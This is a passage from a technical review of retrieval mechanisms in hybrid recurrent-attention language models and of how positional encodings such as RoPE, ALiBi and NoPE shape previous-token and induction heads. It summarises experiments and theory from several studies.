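RecurrentGemma's recurrence stores a vector rather than a matrix of paired keys and values, so it has no obvious way to perform such a lookup. The other two failures have no architectural explanation. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 performs the lookup, but the 12B model it was pruned and distilled from does not. Whether these layers learn to retrieve therefore seems to depend on details of training.

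The effect also depends strongly on what the model has to retrieve. In Nemotron-H, it disappeared when room numbers replaced names such as "kitchen". Shortening the numbers to a single token did not restore it. Granite-4.0-H-Small showed a weak effect for numbers, with a factor of about 1.07.

### Is the recurrent state an addressable memory?

Afendulev and colleagues answer no for retrieval, but Kale and colleagues answer yes for four of the seven hybrids they tested. They disagree mostly because their methods differ in the size of effect they can detect.

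Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, while Kale and colleagues measured changes in probability. Suppose a model considers "garden" 20 times as likely as "kitchen". If that ratio falls by a factor of 2.7, "garden" is still about 7 times as likely, and the model gives the same answer. In Nemotron-H, swapping Alice's and Bob's places lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Even if an effect of this size existed in the experiment that combined two contexts, the value could still nearly always come from the KV cache.

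The result of deleting the KV cache is harder to reconcile with a working recurrent lookup, because no answer from attention was left to compete with it. In a milder version of this test, Kale and colleagues kept the KV cache but skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The share of stories in which the place in the exchanged memory overtook the original answer then rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. So even with less competition from attention, recurrent lookup often fails to determine the answer.

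The experiments also differ in three other ways. First, deleting the KV cache changes the input to every later layer, and the recurrent layers may need normal input from attention to form the right query. Second, the dictionaries contained short arbitrary words, which may be harder for the state to store than common place names, just as numbers were. Third, the experiments used different models. Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer, so it has no purely recurrent final layers where the effect could appear.

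Still, the memory exchange shows that at least four hybrids store some pairs in their recurrent states and read them by cue, which contradicts the general claim that a hybrid's recurrent state is not addressable. Both versions of the memory contained Alice, Bob, the garden and the kitchen, and differed only in who was where. A state that preserved only the general subject of the text could not have shifted the odds towards the right place.

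The narrower claim that hybrids depend on attention for exact retrieval remains well supported. Replacing the outputs of Nemotron-H's last five recurrent layers with averages lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, because attention has usually retrieved the answer before those layers run.

One way to settle the remaining disagreement would be to repeat the dictionary test with only the recurrent state and measure the probability of the correct value relative to the dictionary's other values. If the correct value had even a small advantage, the state would contain a usable record of the pair that exact scoring did not detect.

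### How much attention a hybrid needs, and where

Hybrid models can work well with few attention layers. In early tests with a 48-layer model of 350 million parameters, Dao and Gu obtained the lowest perplexity when about 10% of the layers used attention. Six were enough to beat both pure Mamba-2 and a Transformer. But perplexity is a poor measure of recall. Borobia and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison of 72 models by Wang et al. (not the team that traced induction in Mamba). In that comparison, models with three to six linear-attention layers per softmax layer had recall on a par with a Transformer's. Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 fall within this range, and Jamba, at seven to one, is just outside it.

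Theoretical constructions for hybrids suggest that one attention layer may be enough for a single lookup, but a question that needs several lookups in a row benefits from more. In the two-step questions of Kale and colleagues, every alternating hybrid spread the conversion over about two attention layers. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the cue weakened at one attention layer, a recurrent layer partly rebuilt it, and a later attention layer used it again.

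Within these layers, a minority of heads does most of the retrieval. Eight heads were enough for the lookup in Nemotron-H, five per layer were enough in Jamba, and nine had a large effect in Zamba2. These results don't show that a developer could permanently delete the rest. Michalak and Abreu selected Jamba's heads while the model was running, so different heads could remain active at different steps. A model may also need other heads for other kinds of retrieval.

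Bick and colleagues recommend placing attention near the middle of a new hybrid, because gather and aggregate heads appeared there in the models they studied. The results for hybrids suggest a somewhat later position. The important heads in Zamba2-7B are 58% and 73% of the way through the network, and the conversion in Nemotron-H-8B takes place between 57% and 78%. Kale and colleagues found the conversion in a similar range in ordinary Transformers, so its position does not simply reflect where hybrid designers put attention layers. Attention at the very start would be less useful, because the earlier layers still have to prepare the cue. In Qwen3.5-4B, keeping the KV cache for only the lower half of the attention layers did not preserve retrieval.

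Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that retrieve one short answer. Copying a long passage repeats the same lookup for each new token, so it doesn't necessarily require more heads, but it does require a KV cache that covers the whole passage. An attention layer with a window of 2,048 tokens, like those in RecurrentGemma, cannot directly read anything further back. That information has to reach the answer through intermediate tokens or the recurrent state.

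## Positional encoding and the heads that form

Attention does most of the exact lookup in hybrid models, but it has no built-in representation of token order. Without position information, a first-layer head scores each token by its content alone, so reordering the tokens before the current one would not change its output. Most Transformers therefore use a positional encoding, which supplies information about where each token is.

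The two steps of the induction circuit depend on positional encoding in different ways. The previous-token head must attend one token back, whatever token is there. The induction head must find a match by content, however far back the match is. An encoding that makes one step easier can make the other harder.

### What each encoding adds to the score

The query is at position $i$ and the key is at position $j$, so the distance between them is $\Delta = i - j$. Without positional encoding, the attention score is $q_i^\top k_j$.

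GPT-2 and many other early models use learned absolute positions, which add a trained vector $p_i$ to the token's own vector $e_i$. If $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, the score is

$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W(e_j+p_j) = e_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j$$

Content matching can use the first term, which ignores distance, and a previous-token head can use the last term. For example, if the position vectors are orthonormal, $W = \sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top$ gives a score of 1 for the previous position and 0 for all others. However, the model has to learn a separate term of this sum for each pair of neighbouring positions, and it learns none for positions beyond its training length.

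ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$q_i^\top k_j - m\,\Delta$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, which stays fixed during training. The penalty is smallest for the current token, so position alone can never make a head attend most to the previous one. If all content scores are equal and the text is long, the previous token gets a share $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$ of the attention, which is at most a quarter. This share can be larger if the content scores reduce the head's attention to the current token. An induction head needs a very small slope, because a match 1,000 tokens back loses $1000\,m$ from its score.

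RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed $\theta_l$, and the score becomes

$$\sum_l A_l \cos(\theta_l\,\Delta + \varphi_l)$$

where $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ depend on the query and key before rotation. If a head sets $\varphi_l = -\theta_l$, every cosine peaks at a distance of one token. The table shows the value of three such cosines at different distances.

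| Speed (radians per token) | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fastest pair separates the previous token from its neighbours but nearly peaks again at a distance of 7. The middle pair rules out that second peak. The slowest pair hardly distinguishes the four distances, so it is useless for a previous-token head but good for matching content. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token changes the strength of a match by only about 0.5% over 1,000 tokens.

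NoPE (no positional encoding) adds nothing to the attention score, so content matching works equally well at any distance. The only information about order comes from the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. A first-layer head therefore cannot single out the previous token. Consistent with this, Aryaman Arora and colleagues' two-layer attention model failed at associative recall without position embeddings.

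### How training strengthens a previous-token head

These formulas show what a head could do, but training also has to find the right weights. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) studies this theoretically in a two-layer attention-only Transformer. In each sequence, one trigger token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. Three weight matrices start at zero, and each gets one gradient descent step, beginning with the second layer.

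For absolute positions, they use a result from *Birth of a Transformer*. With a large vocabulary, training gives the link between position $t$ and the one before it a strength roughly proportional to

$$\frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}$$

where $t_q$ is the position of the first trigger. If the trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere, the link at position 200 is only about a twentieth as strong as the one at position 10. The factor $1/t$ arises because the untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens, so the previous token has little influence on the output late in a sequence.

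Wang and Sato compare this with a simple relative encoding that adds a vector $r_{-1}$ to the key one position back, $r_{-2}$ to the key two positions back, and so on. All positions share $r_{-1}$, so what the model learns at one position also helps at the others. The link between $r_{-1}$ and any token is then roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}$$

where $T$ is the sequence length in training. This strength is the same for every token and at every position.

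Even when the previous token's score is constant, its share of attention can fall as the context grows. If it scores 1 and all other tokens score 0, its share is $e/(t+e-1)$, which is less than 3% at position 100. With a score of 10, its share there would be more than 99%. Wang and Sato accordingly find that position stops affecting the prediction once the weights in both layers are large enough.

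Their experiments with small trained models agree with the theory. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model with relative encoding had learned more than 90% of the links it needed. The model with absolute positions had not learned most of the links beyond position 128, even though its training sequences included these positions. If a trigger first appears beyond position 128, this model may fail to connect it with its successor.

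In another test, the models were trained on 128 tokens and evaluated on 256. With absolute positions, the score for attention to the previous token was 0.55 up to position 128 and 0.20 up to position 256. With relative encoding, it was 0.95 and 0.93. Accuracy fell much less than the attention score with absolute positions, from 82.8% to 79.3%, and rose from 87.3% to 89.7% with relative encoding.

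Absolute positional encoding has an advantage when the text contains tokens that never appeared in training. In Wang and Sato's relative encoding, the query comes from the current token, so the model learns to look one position back separately for each token. It hasn't learned to do this for an unfamiliar token, so the induction mechanism does not activate. With absolute encoding, the model links one position to another regardless of the tokens there, so the previous-token head still works.

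Wang and Sato also construct an induction circuit without positional encoding, using three layers. The first layer uses a marker at the start of the text to compute each token's position, the second uses these positions to find the previous token, and the third performs the lookup. For example, a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly gives the marker a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, and the feed-forward block can convert this weight into a position. The construction shows that three layers are enough, but not that training finds this solution or that two layers are too few.

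The theory's main limitation is that it covers a single gradient step per matrix. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions and still has previous-token heads, so longer training can evidently produce them. The theorem also assumes a relative encoding that adds a vector to the keys, whereas RoPE rotates them.

### How pretrained RoPE models look one token back

In a previous-token head, the score should depend on distance and hardly at all on the tokens. Under RoPE, this requires the queries to be nearly the same across tokens before rotation, and likewise the keys, so that $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ stay constant. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models meet this condition well.

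Some heads attend to a fixed distance, which appears as a diagonal line in a plot of attention. In previous-token heads, that distance is one. One study looked for fixed-distance heads in Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens each. It selected heads that on average gave at least 10% of their attention to one particular distance below five tokens. This threshold is low, so many of the selected heads may be much weaker than a textbook previous-token head.

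On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of the average attention they gave to the same distance on meaningful text, and many gave it more than they had on meaningful text. The pattern therefore does not depend on meaningful text. In each model, the queries or the keys of these heads pointed in almost the same direction for every token and varied little in length.

Cheng and colleagues found two ways that models achieve this in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors share a common component, and the head's weights project them mainly onto it. Qwen adds a constant to each query and key that is large enough to outweigh the differences between tokens. Later layers are harder to analyse because their inputs also depend on the preceding text.

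Cheng and colleagues then tested which rotation speeds matter. They left about 10% of the coordinate pairs unrotated, choosing them from the fast, medium or slow group. Attention to the preferred distance fell most without the fast rotations, somewhat less without the medium ones, and least without the slow ones. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues (2024), who had found that Gemma-7B uses fast rotations for positional heads and slow ones for content.

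The same paper proves that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer Transformer. The proof assumes that all token vectors share a component and that the cosines of the faster rotations add up to a sharp peak at one distance. Training updates one layer and then the other, and most of the weights stay fixed. These conditions are sufficient for the head to form, but the proof does not show that they are necessary.

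### Removing the rotation from one head

The formula for RoPE also suggests a causal test. Each cosine can be written as the sum of two parts:

$$A_l\cos(\theta_l\Delta+\varphi_l) = A_l\cos\varphi_l\,\cos(\theta_l\Delta) - A_l\sin\varphi_l\,\sin(\theta_l\Delta)$$

The first part is the same for a token one position back and a token one position ahead, so only the second part distinguishes the two directions. For the fastest pair in the table above, removing the second part lowers the value at distance 1 from 1 to 0.29 but leaves the value at distance 0 unchanged at 0.54, so the pair now favours the current token over the previous one.

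Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed this directional part from one head at a time in three pretrained models and measured the loss on an induction task. In Pythia-410M, the loss rose most, from 0.52 to 2.24, when it was removed from head 2 in layer 5. This head attends to the previous token more strongly than any of the model's other 383 heads. The most affected heads in Pythia-1.4B, where the loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11, and Llama-3-8B, where it rose from 0.30 to 0.91, also ranked first or second in their models by this measure.

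Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Most of the other strong previous-token heads also had almost no effect, perhaps because several of them are redundant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one particular head in each model feeds the induction circuit, but it does not show that every previous-token head contributes.

Li also looked for signs of the rotation in the weights alone. The query and key weights combine into a matrix, and imaginary parts in its eigenvalues indicate that it rotates vectors. For each of seven models, Li took the five heads that attended most strongly to the previous token and ranked them among all the model's heads by their share of rotation. The table gives the median percentile of the five heads in each model.

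| Model | Positional encoding | Percentile for rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

All three RoPE models rank far above the other four. This separation would occur by chance with a probability of 1 in 35, the lowest possible with seven models. The evidence for ALiBi is thinner because it comes from one model, BLOOM. Its previous-token heads resemble those of the models with learned positions, as expected if the rotation in the weights comes from RoPE.

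Random weights already have a large share of rotation, about 0.61 on Li's scale. During training, the typical head in a RoPE model falls to between 0.40 and 0.45, while the strongest previous-token heads stay near 0.61. Their percentile is therefore high partly because the other heads' share falls.

Li tracked this process across the public training checkpoints of two Pythia models. Attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction appeared in the same period. The head's high rank for directional rotation emerged together with its behaviour, so that rank could not have been used to predict which head would take on this function.

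### Training without the usual solution

A trained circuit can depend on a feature even if the model could have learned to work without it. Li tested this in a toy setting by penalising the usual solution from the start of training. The models had two attention layers, a width of 128 and four heads per layer. Each sequence used a new rule that usually determined which token followed which, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier pairs.

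| Encoding and constraint | Relative time until induction formed |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute, no constraint | 1 (600 steps) |
| Learned absolute, symmetric weights | 2.9 |
| RoPE, no constraint | 1 (940 steps) |
| RoPE, symmetric weights | 1.7 |
| RoPE, directional part suppressed | 1.4 |

The times are relative to the unconstrained model with the same encoding. Every model eventually learned the task. When the RoPE model could not use the directional part, it learned a previous-token head that relied on cosines alone. This head would score the next token as highly as the previous one, but the causal mask hides the next token. Models with RoPE therefore usually build the head with the directional part but can also build it without.

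The unconstrained toy models with learned positions found a strongly asymmetric solution, while the previous-token heads in the larger models GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo are closer to symmetric. The same toy models also learned faster than the RoPE models. This is compatible with Wang and Sato's theory, which concerns how well the head works late in a sequence, while Li measured how soon the model learns the task.

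### One critical head or many

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Gu who co-wrote *Mamba*) argue that RoPE tends to concentrate positional processing in one early head. They trained six-layer Transformers to give the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence. This toy task requires recognising the words and comparing their positions, but not copying.

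The model with RoPE learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy, followed by the one with absolute positions. The ALiBi model had difficulty, and the models with NoPE or a relative encoding that adds a learned number for each distance to the attention score failed entirely. When the researchers zeroed one head at a time in the RoPE model, zeroing one first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while zeroing any other had a negligible effect. They report this dependence on a single head only for RoPE.

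Heads are hard to compare between these models because some of the models never learned the task. If a model cannot measure the distance between two words, no head can be critical for doing so, and the absence of a critical head is weak evidence about the encoding. A fairer comparison would include only models with similar accuracy.

Li's results for GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions, also suggest that heavy dependence on a single head for part of the circuit is not specific to RoPE. Removing the asymmetric part of one induction head's weights raised the induction loss from 0.21 to 1.77, an increase about 15 times the next-largest effect. However, this intervention differs from zeroing a head, and it targeted an induction head rather than a previous-token head.

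Relative encoding fails in one of these papers and does well in the other because the term covers two designs. Gu and colleagues' version adds a number that depends only on distance. The version that Wang and Sato analysed adds a vector to the key, so its effect also depends on the query, and a token can influence how far back the head attends. Attending to the previous token doesn't require this interaction, so an encoding that fails the distance task may still support a previous-token head.

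### Copying strings longer than those in training

In string-copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, the positional encoding strongly affected how well Transformers copied strings longer than the 50 letters they had trained on. ALiBi and NoPE did far better than RoPE, and Hard-ALiBi did best, with almost perfect copying up to 1,000 letters.

Hard-ALiBi replaces ALiBi's gradual penalty with a sharp cut-off:

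$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} q_i^\top k_j & \text{if } \Delta < m \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At any position in the text, a head with $m = 2$ can attend only to the current and previous tokens. Other heads have no such limit and use no positional information. Jelassi and colleagues' theoretical construction uses these two kinds of head for n-gram lookup, and neither kind has to change for longer strings.

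RoPE lacks this separation. When a model copies a string of $L$ letters, the next letter to copy is always about $L$ positions back. Suppose a content match uses a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.01 radians per token and scores highest at distance 0. The pair contributes 88% of its maximum at a distance of 50 but −84% at a distance of 1,000, where a correct match lowers the right letter's score. Slower pairs avoid this problem, but training on short strings does little to favor them. This could explain RoPE's poor results, though the copying scores alone do not test it.

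NoPE has no such problem with the search, but finding the previous token may become harder. If the model infers its position from a weight of $1/t$, the weights at neighbouring positions differ by about 0.0004 at position 50 and 0.000001 at position 1,000. ALiBi keeps nearby tokens easy to find at any length, but penalises attention to the distant match. Both weaknesses should grow gradually with length, which is consistent with NoPE and ALiBi copying better than RoPE but worse than Hard-ALiBi.

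The ranking is different on prefix-key lookup, where the query comes before the text. ALiBi and NoPE fell behind the recurrent models, but Hard-ALiBi did not. One likely reason for ALiBi's result is that the query gets farther away as the text grows, which increases the penalty on attending to it. This cannot explain NoPE's result, because NoPE has no distance penalty.

These results all come from models trained on synthetic strings, which were much shorter than the texts used to train language models. They are good evidence about how copying extends to new lengths, but weaker evidence about which encoding is best for a language model. Llama-3-8B and the Pythia models use RoPE and have working induction circuits. Both were trained on texts of thousands of tokens, which encouraged matching that works over long distances.

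### Hybrids with no encoding in their attention layers

In a hybrid model, attention may not need a positional encoding because the recurrent layers process tokens in order. If the recurrent layers perform the previous-token step, as in the theoretical constructions for hybrids, the attention layers only have to match content, which attention without positional encoding is well suited to do.

Several hybrids, including Jamba, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, use no positional encoding in their full-attention layers. Lieber and colleagues trained a smaller version of Jamba with RoPE and found similar performance. They suggest that the Mamba layers before the first attention layer provide the information about token order. Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, combines full attention with Kimi Delta Attention, and its developers found that omitting positional encoding worked better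 on long texts than adding RoPE. Falcon-H1 keeps RoPE.

The comparisons for Jamba and Kimi Linear used benchmark scores, which don't show whether the same heads form with and without RoPE. Kale and colleagues partly answered this question by finding lookup heads in Nemotron-H, which show that heads can learn to search by content without positional encoding when recurrent layers come first. Lieber and colleagues reported induction-like attention patterns that also suggest this.

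Much less is known about the first step. Michalak and Abreu's experiments on RecurrentGemma suggest that recurrent layers can prepare the tokens for attention by themselves, but do not show how. Researchers could help settle this by training the same hybrid with and without RoPE and measuring how strongly each head attends to the previous token. If the recurrence has replaced the previous-token head, such heads should be rare in both versions. If they appear only with RoPE, the attention layers can still form them, but retrieval does not depend on them.
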